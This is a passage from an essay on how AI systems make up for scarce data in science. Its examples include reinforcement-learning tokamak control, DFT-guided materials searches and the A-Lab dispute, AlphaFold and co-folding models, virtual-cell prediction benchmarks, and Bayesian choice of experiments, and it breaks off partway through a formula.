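A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Physicists prefer tall, narrow plasmas because they keep their heat better, but these are unstable. A small shift up or down grows exponentially until the plasma hits the wall. On EXL-50U, a tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN, 95 of 251 recent discharges ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 77 percent of these disruptions to vertical drift.

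Engineers usually calculate the currents for a tokamak's magnetic coils in advance and add separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. They have to redo much of this work for each new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced the precalculated currents and separate controllers with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high. Ten thousand times a second, the network reads magnetic sensors and coil currents and sets the voltage for each of 19 coils. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained the network entirely in simulation.

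The simulator calculates how currents in the coils and the vessel wall change when a voltage is applied. It then finds the plasma shape for which the magnetic force balances the pressure:

J × B = ∇p

Here J is the electric current density in the plasma, B is the magnetic field and ∇p is the change in pressure from place to place. The simulator also calculates what TCV's sensors would read, so the network gets the same kind of input as on the real machine.

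The reward measures how close the plasma is to what the experimenters asked for, such as a certain current and an outline given by 32 points. The training program converts each error into a score between 0 and 1 and combines the scores so that the worst one matters most, for example by taking their geometric mean. With equally weighted scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, raising the worst score by 0.1 increases this mean about seven times as much as raising one of the others by 0.1. The network therefore gets little reward for perfecting the current while the shape drifts.

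Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and usually took one to three days. A second, larger network, the critic, learned to predict future reward and was used to train the first. The critic could be large because only the first network had to run on TCV, where it had 50 millionths of a second for each decision.

On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the network. In a basic test, the network's average error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the current and 0.75 centimetres for the plasma's outline; the researchers had aimed for 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. The network also held a plasma so tall that, by the reported growth rate, an uncorrected shift of a hundredth of a millimetre would have become a centimetre in five thousandths of a second. In another experiment, it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.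 Degrave and colleagues concede that engineers could probably have managed this with existing methods, but only with a great deal of work.

### How the team dealt with simulation errors

The simulator doesn't calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma, and describes their effects with a few adjustable numbers instead. The researchers didn't know the right values for any given experiment, so they drew new ones for each simulated run from ranges that earlier TCV experiments suggested. They didn't give the network these values, so it had to find a strategy that worked for all of them.

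The researchers also measured the delays, noise and voltage offsets of the real equipment and added these to the simulator. When a run reached conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, they stopped it and gave the network a large penalty, so that it learned to avoid those conditions. They used a similar method for a fault in TCV's power supplies, which can stick at zero when a current changes direction. After they penalised currents near zero, the network learned to use a higher voltage to carry the current past zero.

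On TCV, the controller also received a real measurement every ten-thousandth of a second, so it could correct the effects of small simulator errors before they built up the way they do in a long imagined game.

Each simulated run still began from a plasma state reconstructed from an earlier TCV experiment, and experiments also supplied the ranges for the unknown values. But the researchers doubted that TCV's archive could have replaced the simulator. It held few or no examples of unfamiliar plasma shapes, and collecting more would have required a controller that could already produce them.

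### Fusion control since 2022

By October 2026, learned magnetic controllers had run on five tokamaks, according to *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026). The experiments on DIII-D, in San Diego, are the most informative about what happens when the real plasma differs from the simulated plasma. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues trained each controller in less than a day, and the controllers worked from the first discharge without further tuning.

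One controller had trained on a plasma heated only in short bursts at 2 megawatts. When the researchers used it with continuous heating at 7.5 megawatts, it kept control, but its errors grew until the heating stopped. Another controller let the plasma's outer edge move much closer to the wall when the heating was stronger than in its training. Subbotin and colleagues then trained new controllers with measured temperature and density profiles, scaled up or down for each run. These held the shape within 1.5 centimetres and the centre within 1 centimetre, with no visible disturbance when the heating changed. The better training conditions extended the range in which the controllers could be trusted, and none of the controllers needed to practise on DIII-D.

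Learned controllers have not clearly outperformed the ones that engineers design. In seven discharges on EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues found that their learned controller was about as accurate as the standard one, typically within 1 to 5 millimetres, and used the coils less. Most machines still use conventional feedback. The main gain so far is that setting up a new plasma shape takes days of computing and much less engineering. Researchers have also moved beyond magnetic control. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that Princeton researchers tested PACMAN, software that lets AI make split-second decisions while people set the goals, in five experiments on a real machine.

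A harder test will come from SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building to produce more fusion energy than it takes to sustain the plasma, which no tokamak has done. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes a newer simulator, TORAX, which does calculate how heat, current and matter move through the core of the plasma. CFS can use it to simulate millions of discharges before switching SPARC on. Google has invested in CFS, so it has a stake in the outcome. Shankland wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (August 2026) that SPARC would start operating in the coming months. Its first discharges should show how well simulations checked against older tokamaks predict the behavior of a much more powerful one.

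### What density functional theory calculates

Materials scientists also have equations to work from. Quantum mechanics describes the electrons that hold a material together, but the exact description depends on three coordinates for every electron. With ten grid points per coordinate, describing ten electrons would take 10³⁰ numbers. *Density functional theory* (DFT) uses only the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point, which takes 1,000 numbers on the same grid.

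In the 1960s physicists proved that the density determines the lowest energy the electrons can have. A DFT program looks for the density that minimises

E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + U[n] + E_xc[n]

T is the electrons' energy of motion, V their attraction to the atomic nuclei and U their average repulsion from one another. The last term, E_xc, corrects for what the others leave out, mainly the way electrons avoid each other. Nobody knows its exact form, so programs approximate it, and most of DFT's errors come from that approximation.

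A calculation for a crystal with a few dozen atoms in its repeating unit typically takes hours on a computer cluster. Computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take about eight times as long. It is still far cheaper than making a sample.

Chemists use the energy to judge whether a crystal should be stable. If some mixture of other materials containing the same atoms has a lower energy, the crystal can release energy by breaking down into that mixture. The difference is usually only tens of millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, so small errors in DFT can change whether a crystal is predicted to be stable.

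### GNoME's search for stable crystals

DeepMind's GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), published in 2023, used a neural network to decide which crystals were worth a DFT calculation. It started from about 48,000 stable materials, 20,000 known from experiments and 28,000 from earlier calculations, according to Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*. Kohli leads DeepMind's science programme. The search repeated four steps:

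1. A program proposed new crystals, for instance by swapping elements in known ones.
2. The network predicted each crystal's energy, which takes a tiny fraction of the time that DFT needs.
3. DFT calculated the energies of the most promising candidates.
4. The results, good and bad, went into the training data for the next round.

This resembles how AlphaZero learned, with DFT in place of the rules of the game. As the network improved, the share of its chosen candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 10 percent to over 80 percent. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with known materials. About 380,000 remained among the most stable when the new structures were also compared with each other, roughly eight times the number of stable materials the search had started with.

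Learned shortcuts of this kind are now common. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) collected 2,507 published comparisons between AI and other methods of scientific analysis in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*. Where AI replaced conventional simulation and similar computing, it was about 614 times cheaper on average and more accurate in 48 percent of cases. For GNoME, though, DFT both produced the training data and checked the network's predictions. The loop could correct the network's mistakes but not DFT's own, which entered the training data as if they were correct.

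Kohli says GNoME contributed 800 years' worth of scientific progress. That figure depends on treating a predicted structure as a discovery, and he acknowledges that laboratories still have to make and test the most promising ones. Others had independently made 736 of the structures by the time DeepMind published, which is good evidence that many of the predictions are right but weak evidence that the materials are useful. Two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Thousands of entries contain rare radioactive elements, which rules out most applications.

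Searches for new materials can also overcount discoveries. DFT databases give every atom a fixed place in a repeating pattern, but in real crystals two similar elements often share the same places at random. A search can therefore list several ordered structures as separate discoveries when a chemist trying to make them would get the same disordered, and perhaps already known, material each time.

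### The A-Lab and the dispute over its results

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California used a robot laboratory, the A-Lab, to try to make compounds that DFT had predicted to be stable or nearly so. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A model trained on published syntheses suggests up to five recipes for each target by looking for similar materials, and a second model suggests a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software identifies the compounds in the product from this pattern. If less than half of the product is the target, another program uses DFT energies and the reactions seen so far to propose a better recipe.

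*Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* recounts that the paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Critics, including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, examined the products and concluded in 2024 that none was new. They argued that the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable and that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which elements shared positions in the crystal at random.

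The team replied in January 2026 with a correction to the paper (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). They wrote that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They analysed the other 40 X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 and calling four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this analysis. The paper now reports 36 successes from 57 targets and counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

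The critics largely won the argument about novelty. The corrected result is still evidence that a robot laboratory can make compounds for which its software had no recipe, though many samples contained substantial by-products. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still decide what it should investigate, and a graduate student gets a message when a rack jams at night.

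A better test of prediction is whether a material has the property it was chosen for. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers reported such a test of MatterGen, an AI model that proposes crystals with requested properties. They asked for a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made one of the proposals, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169, about 15 percent below the target. Tantalum and chromium had again mixed at random in the sample, and it is disputed whether the compound was new. But the property was roughly right, as it should be, since DFT can calculate it directly from how sharply the energy E rises when the volume V changes: B = V · d²E/dV².

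### Where a simulator can replace experiments

Both cases suggest that the simulator's equations have to be accurate enough to distinguish good candidates from bad ones, and that the property that matters has to follow from what they calculate. When both conditions are met, a learner with weak sample efficiency can practise as much as it needs to, and premise 3 fails much as it does in mathematics. More computing doesn't help if either condition isn't met, because a DFT program will give the same wrong answer every time, whereas a laboratory can average out random noise by repeating a measurement.

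Some of the A-Lab's failures are examples of this. DFT puts LaMnO₃ at 120 meV per atom above the threshold for stability, although chemists have made it many times. The A-Lab's targets were supposed to be within 10 meV per atom of the threshold, so a 120 meV error can easily make an impossible target look promising. When the A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, which is stable according to DFT, it got LaMnO₃ every time. Szymanski and colleagues think that errors in the calculations probably explain three of the 17 failures.

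Most of the other failures were unrelated to the target's stability. In 11 cases the reactions were too slow. In one an ingredient evaporated, and in another the sample melted and formed a glass. Regrinding some of the failed samples by hand and heating them to a higher temperature produced two more of the targets. Among the 57 targets, the calculated margin of stability showed no clear relation to whether the A-Lab succeeded, but all the targets had passed the same screening, so their margins differed little.

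### Why synthesis is hard to simulate

DFT compares the energy of the ingredients with the energy of the product. A chemist also needs to know how quickly one turns into the other, which depends on the energy barrier the atoms have to cross. The rate is proportional to exp(−E_a/kT), where E_a is the height of the barrier, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 kelvin, an error of 0.2 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate tenfold. A powder has many possible barriers, and which ones matter depends on the size of the grains and how well they are mixed.

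Simulating the atoms directly would take far too long. Atoms vibrate so fast that a simulation has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. The A-Lab heated its samples for four hours, so simulating that heating would take about 10¹⁹ steps, and each sample contains more atoms than any computer can track.

So the A-Lab relied mainly on what chemists had already published. Of the 36 compounds it made, 30 came from recipes suggested by the models trained on the literature, and those recipes worked better when the literature included a closely related material. This is transfer, the third substitute for missing data, and it is weakest for the least familiar materials. Even with transfer, only 30 percent of the 353 recipes produced their target.

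Calculations based on a rough theory did help the A-Lab choose its next experiment, so it could learn more from a few hundred real ones. In one case, the first recipes formed intermediate compounds that would release only 8 meV per atom in becoming the target, so the reaction stalled. The program found a route through a different intermediate that would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 percent. The A-Lab also recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds. It could skip testing a new recipe that would lead to intermediates already on record, which cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80 percent for some targets.

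### Why high-temperature superconductors are harder still

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance because its electrons form pairs. In conventional superconductors, vibrations of the crystal bind the pairs, and physicists can extend DFT to estimate the temperature below which a material superconducts. Such calculations predicted that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would superconduct near room temperature under enormous pressure. In 2019 experimenters reported that it superconducted at about 250 kelvin, or −23 °C, at roughly 1.7 million times atmospheric pressure.

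That is of little use for power lines. The copper-based superconductors discovered in 1986 work at ordinary pressure and at much higher temperatures than most conventional ones, but their electrons repel each other so strongly that approximating their interactions by an average fails. The usual approximations in DFT wrongly predict that La₂CuO₄, the insulating starting material for one family of these superconductors, conducts electricity. Physicists still disagree about what binds the electrons into pairs, so nobody can write a program that reliably scores a proposed compound.

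Kohli lists designing high-temperature superconductors among the problems AI will tackle. GNoME's method can narrow the search by suggesting crystals that are likely to be stable, but it can't predict which will superconduct at high temperatures. To find that out, an AI system would have to look for patterns in the materials people have already measured, or make new samples and cool them to test for superconductivity.

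## Proteins and cells: one field with a large archive, one without

The equations that describe a crystal also apply to the atoms in a protein or a cell. But the folding of even a moderate-sized protein is too complicated to simulate reliably, and nobody can simulate a whole cell atom by atom, so AI systems in biology learn mainly from experimental data. Biologists have collected protein structures in a public archive since 1971, but they have measured the responses of cells on a large scale for only about ten years. AI has done far better with proteins than with cells.

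### Half a century of protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. The order of the amino acids is easy to read from DNA. Finding the shape takes months to years of laboratory work, such as growing a crystal of the protein and measuring how it scatters X-rays. For more than 50 years, researchers tried to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence alone.

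The archive, the Protein Data Bank, held nearly 200,000 structures of proteins and other large biological molecules by October 2022. At least 60,000 scientists had contributed to it, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*. Repeating their work would cost around $19 billion by the estimate in *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, or roughly $95,000 per structure. When the archive was about half that size, *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gave a lower estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion, based on about $70,000 per structure.

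DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from the protein structures released by April 2018. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that around 100,000 different proteins had a known structure. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) noted in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that experiments still covered only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins.

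### Evolution as a source of data

A hundred thousand examples is not many for a neural network. AlphaFold made up for much of the shortage with protein sequences. One of its databases held 2.2 billion of them, grouped into 66 million families.

Related protein sequences contain indirect evidence about shape. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation replaces one with a larger amino acid, the protein may not fold properly unless another mutation makes its neighbour smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together over millions of years, and biologists can see this when they line up versions of the protein from hundreds of species. The surviving sequences show combinations of amino acids that work, without biologists having to test each one in a laboratory.

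AlphaFold keeps two tables. One has a row for each related sequence, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. In each of 48 processing blocks, the network uses patterns in the sequences to update the pair table, and uses the pair table to guide how it processes the sequences. The distances between positions must also fit a possible shape, so for any positions i, j and k, they must satisfy d_ik ≤ d_ij + d_jk. The network therefore updates each pair's entry using the other two sides of such triangles. A final stage calculates coordinates for the atoms, and the network then takes its output as input and refines it.

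Building geometry into the network reduced what it had to learn from examples. The final stage works the same way whichever direction the protein faces, so the network doesn't need separate examples for each orientation. Training still took around 10 million samples, which were initially stretches of up to 256 amino acids, so the network was trained on parts of the same proteins many times.

### Training on its own confident predictions

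The developers also made use of proteins whose shape nobody had measured:

1. They trained a first network on experimental structures.
2. This network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences.
3. They kept the predictions in which it was most confident.
4. They trained a new network from scratch, taking 75 percent of the samples from these predictions and 25 percent from experimental structures.

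Training on these predictions considerably improved accuracy, although no experiment had confirmed them. Repeated training on unchecked output can ruin a model, but this was a single round, and the training data still included the real structures.

AlphaFold's confidence also served as a rough check on its predictions. On 10,795 newer structures, its confidence had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual accuracy. Even an unreliable filter can help a good deal. Suppose 70 percent of the predictions are good, and the filter keeps 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. The share of good predictions among those kept is then 0.63/(0.63 + 0.06), or 91 percent.

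The new network got only part of each protein and a sample of the related sequences, so it had to learn to reach the same structure as the first from less evidence. But the method adds no measurements, and it can't correct an error that the first network makes with confidence.

### How accurate AlphaFold is

In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP14, a blind test on protein structures that experimenters had determined but not yet published. Excluding the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and the next best method's was 2.8. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

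Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and had no close relatives in it. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, so AlphaFold had learned to do more than copy similar structures.

AlphaFold depends more heavily on related sequences. Its accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 of them, while having more than 100 adds little. Removing one of its two large collections of environmental sequences lowered the average CASP14 score by less than one point out of 100, and removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. AlphaFold is also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

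A public database now offers more than 214 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. That is about a thousand times the number of structures determined by experiment.

### Drug molecules and antibodies

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. Older programs usually treated the protein as rigid and tried the drug molecule in different positions. Newer systems, called co-folding models, predict the shapes of both together, which matters because a pocket can change shape when a molecule enters it. They start from random atom positions and remove the randomness step by step, so repeated runs can give different answers.

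Many drug molecules resemble ones already in the archive, so a model's high average score may reflect memorization. A test called Runs N' Poses sorts its cases by how closely both the pocket and the molecule's position in it match a training example. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) examines seven co-folding models with this problem in mind and finds that predicted structures are more likely to be right when they agree. Chemists can use this agreement to decide which predictions to trust before they run an experiment.

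Predicting how strongly a drug binds is a separate task. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that co-folding models do this better for familiar families of proteins, but no better for familiar drug molecules. In unfamiliar families, the correlation between predicted and measured strength was 0.26 higher for new molecules than for familiar ones, though the uncertainty ranged from 0.01 to 0.50. The paper used only one measure of chemical similarity. Even so, a chemist seeking a new drug for a well-studied protein probably has more reason to trust these models than one working on a protein from a little-studied family.

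*Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar weakness in other programs that score drug binding. They did much worse on new proteins than on the standard test, but a small amount of data about each new protein narrowed the gap.

However, the models have learned something that also applies to new cases. *zPocket* (2026) describes a program that finds pockets using the numbers a co-folding model calculates internally. The program beat the alternatives on pockets missing from the older records, at every level of similarity to the training data.

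Some of the evidence that AlphaFold relied on is missing for antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise invaders. The loops that bind the target arise anew in each person's immune system, so the antibody and its target have no shared evolutionary history in which matching changes could build up. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tests four models on 170 contacts between antibodies and their targets and, separately, on 274 contacts between other proteins. With 170 independent cases, a measured success rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7.5 percentage points, so scarce data also make it harder to tell which model is best.

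### Predicting how cells respond

A human cell has about 20,000 genes that encode proteins, and it makes RNA copies of the active ones. Biologists measure a gene's activity by counting these copies. To learn what a gene does, they reduce its activity with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, then count the RNA from all the other genes in each of hundreds or thousands of cells. To learn what a drug does, they add it to cells and count the RNA in the same way.

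The task is to predict every gene's new activity from the cell's starting state and the intervention. More than 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because their mechanism doesn't change the disease across patients. A *virtual cell*, a model that reliably predicted how cells respond to interventions, could screen out many of these failures early.

Several groups trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, much as AI companies train language models on text. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five of these networks and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple methods.

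One test used leukaemia cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The crude method added the two separate effects:

y_AB = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_A and y_B are the measured activities after each single change, and y_0 is the activity in untreated cells. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this sum. The sum can't predict interactions, in which changing two genes together has an effect that the separate changes wouldn't suggest. About 4 percent of the possible interactions in the full data were real, and no model found them better than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

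Another test involved genes that the models had never seen switched off. Here the baseline was

Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b

G contains a list of ten numbers for each gene whose activity the experimenters measured, and P contains a list of ten for each gene they switched off. W contains 100 fitted weights that combine a list from G with a list from P, and b contains each measured gene's average activity across the training experiments. No deep model consistently beat this formula, or even b alone.

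Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, so an error in running the models is less likely. Other studies had similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at Pfizer, beat the best deep models with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, and *Systema* found that averages did about as well as established models on ten datasets. In 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported a similar result for four datasets.

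### The dispute over scores and noise

Some researchers think the usual scores don't show what the deep models can do. Most genes barely respond to any one intervention, so predicting the average produces a small total error but gives a biologist no information about the gene in question. A model that finds the right genes but exaggerates the changes may get a worse score. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer comparisons in which large models do better on some measures, and it describes the question as open.

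*SCALE* (2026) describes a deep model whose predicted changes correlated at 0.75 with the measured ones on a widely used dataset, compared with 0.15 for a linear baseline. But the baseline's squared error was about 25 times as large on this dataset as on another in the same paper, so the baseline may have been poorly constructed. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had found this problem in an earlier comparison, where the linear model seems to have predicted no change for every gene absent from its training data.

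Noise limits how well any model can score. RNA counts vary by chance, and the instruments miss many copies. If two repeats of an experiment have a correlation of r, even a perfect prediction of the true response will have a correlation of only about √r with either one. At r = 0.25, that is about 0.5. Noise also gives simple methods an advantage, because a flexible network can mistake random variation in its training data for a pattern. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that all four of their datasets came from cancer cells and that they didn't remove experiments in which the intervention may have failed.

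### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, started an annual contest in 2025 to settle such questions with new data. It reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released some of the results and asked for predictions of the rest. More than 1,200 teams took part. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models didn't consistently beat simple baselines, and that almost all of them had a larger average error than the baseline. The winning team combined a neural network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene responds to any intervention.

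Teams also found they could raise one of the scores by exaggerating all their predictions. The next year, Arc used six measures instead of three.

It also made the task harder. As Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains, biologists most need predictions for cells that are hard to experiment on, such as rare types and those that don't multiply outside the body. Teams therefore received data only on untreated cells from unfamiliar cell lines, though they could use any experiments on other cells. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the results for the three cell lines in the final test:

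| Place | Team | Score | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina, a DNA-sequencing company | 0.4399 | Its own atlas, covering over 200 cell lines |
| 2 | FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 datasets from published research |
| 3 | Xaira, a drug company | 0.3263 | Over 37 million cells, partly its own data |

The leading teams all started from responses measured in other cells and adjusted them for the new cell. Researchers had already published the effects of turning down 298 of the 300 genes in two other cell lines. Xaira had a large neural network, but it too combined the network's output with results from earlier experiments and applied a statistical correction.

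Even the best entries mostly missed how responses differed between cell types. During the contest's validation stage, measured responses to the same intervention had a similarity of 0.55 across cell types, but the responses predicted by the ten leading models had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. An intervention typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted changes in about 500. The models did worst on a brain cancer line in which reducing one gene's activity typically changed that of about 100 others. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models don't yet add much beyond looking up a measurement from another cell line.

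### CellGemma

A result from 1 December 2026 is more encouraging. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh et al., 2026) describes a language model from Google DeepMind and its partners that was trained on 564 million cells, then fine-tuned on 15,905 interventions, including drugs, gene changes and immune signals. CellGemma predicts only how a response differs from the average response, so it doesn't have to learn what a simple baseline already provides.

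Across 32 tests on unfamiliar cases, CellGemma recovered 49 percent of the signal that a model could recover given the noise. Predicting the average response recovered 33 percent, and the best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31 percent. The gain was smaller where the task was hard. For unfamiliar genes in the Virtual Cell Challenge data, CellGemma's predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with the measurements, compared with 0.11 for the average response. The eight competing methods didn't include the additive or linear baselines that had beaten deep models in 2025.

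The team also tried the model on a practical problem. Some thyroid cancer cells carry little GPNMB, a surface protein that engineered immune cells can use to find them. CellGemma screened 15,000 compounds by computer for ones that might increase GPNMB. In laboratory tests of compounds that were new to the model, some increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. This is good evidence that the model can find useful compounds. Whether it does so better than a specialist depends on how many of the specialist's own choices would have worked.

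### More measurement or better learners

Protein structure was unusually well suited to a network that needs many examples. Most proteins in the archive have one main shape, which laboratories around the world record as the same kind of list of atom positions. But a cell's response depends on the type of cell, its condition, the dose and the time since the intervention. Much of the work on FlowState had to go into making results from different laboratories comparable. Cell research also has no equivalent of the 2.2 billion sequences, because evolution hasn't left a record of how each type of cell reacts to a drug.

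More measurement can fill only some of the gaps. The Arc Institute used about 1,000 cells per intervention in 2025. At that rate, reducing the activity of each of 20,000 genes separately takes 20 million cells for one cell type, which large laboratories can manage. But testing all of the roughly 200 million pairs of those genes in one cell type would take 200 billion cells, about 350 times as many as CellGemma trained on. However much funding biologists get, models will have to predict most combinations from a small sample.

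The kind of data matters too. In the comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the most accurate method was a linear model that had learned from interventions in another cell line. Learning from large collections of untreated cells helped little. That makes sense, because data from untreated cells can show which genes tend to be active together, but not which one controls the other. Illumina (2026) likewise attributes its win to its atlas of interventions. Its lead over FlowState was five times the gap between second and seventh place. Illumina sells sequencing equipment, so it has an interest in this explanation.

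In October, Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced $1.8 billion for open data on cells, from partners including the US government, Google DeepMind and Meta. More than $500 million of this appears to be earlier federal spending on datasets that the project will reuse. The full $1.8 billion is about a tenth of the estimated cost of repeating the work in the Protein Data Bank.

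The case for better learners is also strong. AlphaFold's rivals in CASP14 could use the same public archive, but the best of them had almost three times AlphaFold's median error. FlowState came second in the 2026 challenge without a laboratory or a large pretrained network. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Zelezniak, 2026) describes a linear method that can adapt to a new cell line from as few as ten measured interventions. AI that chooses which ten to measure might learn even more from them.

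So cell biology needs both data and better networks, and the data have to come first. DeepMind could build AlphaFold in a few years because other people had spent decades building the archive of protein structures. Together with sequences from evolution and the network's own predictions, that archive made premise 3, that nothing can replace the missing examples, false for most proteins. The premise still largely holds for cells, and a better network can't work out how one cell type differs from the rest if none of its data reflect the difference.

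### A low bar for being superhuman

No biologist can, unaided, work out the position of every atom in a protein from its sequence of 300 amino acids, or predict how thousands of genes will respond to a drug. A program can therefore be superhuman at these tasks and still be too inaccurate to use. Specialists already relied on programs to predict structures before AlphaFold, so AlphaFold beat other people's software in the CASP14 contest.

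Experiments are a more demanding standard. AlphaFold's structures were about as accurate as experimental ones for most of the CASP14 proteins, and AlphaFold can produce a structure in minutes. Virtual cells are still far from replacing the experiments whose results they predict. Neither kind of system is built to do what biologists do best, such as deciding what to study and noticing when a strange result isn't a mistake.

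## Laboratory biology and chemistry: AI that chooses real experiments

No laboratory can test every drug on every type of cell, so researchers must choose which experiments to run. One well-chosen experiment can replace many badly chosen ones. If AI systems became good enough at choosing, they might need only the few observations a data-scarce field offers, even without a simulator or a large archive of data.

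### How few experiments could be enough

Suppose that one of a million equally likely hypotheses is true, and a researcher can run error-free yes-or-no tests. If each test rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, the researcher will find the true one in 20 tests, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Testing the hypotheses one at a time would take about half a million tests on average.

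Noise raises the minimum. Picking out one of a million hypotheses takes log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9, bits of information. An error-free test that halves the field yields one bit. If the answer is right only 90 percent of the time, the test yields

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

The researcher then needs at least 19.9/0.53 tests, or 38. Simply running each of the 20 tests five times and accepting the majority answer would take 100 tests and still leave a 16 percent chance that at least one majority is wrong. It is better to choose each test based on all the answers so far.

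Tests that split the hypotheses unevenly can still be useful. An error-free test that separates a tenth of the hypotheses from the rest yields 0.47 bits of information on average, so about 43 such tests could be enough to find the right hypothesis among a million. But testing just one of the million yields only 0.00002 bits on average, because the answer is almost certainly no.

This calculation assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. Before 1986 few physicists looking for better superconductors would have listed copper oxides, and choosing better tests of the materials they did list would not have led them to copper oxides. The calculation also assumes that the researcher can find tests that each rule out a large share of the hypotheses. Biologists sometimes can, for instance by blocking a chain of reactions in a cell, which tests every hypothesis that depends on that chain. But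 an experiment with a drug usually shows only whether that one drug works.

Background knowledge helps most when candidates must be tested one at a time in the laboratory. If the literature narrows a million candidates to a thousand, and each test rules out half the remaining candidates, finding the right one takes about 10 tests instead of 20. If each test checks only one candidate, the same narrowing cuts the average number of tests from half a million to about 500. An AI system that has read most of the literature should therefore have its largest advantage in problems such as finding a drug.

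### How to choose the next experiment

The standard method is called Bayesian optimisation. It repeats four steps:

1. A model trained on the results so far predicts the outcome of each possible experiment.
2. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, for example from how much several versions of the model disagree.
3. The program calculates the expected gain from each experiment, and the laboratory runs the one with the largest.
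4. The new result goes into the training data.

If μ is the predicted result, σ its uncertainty and f* the best result so far, a common formula is

expected gain = (μ − f*) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ

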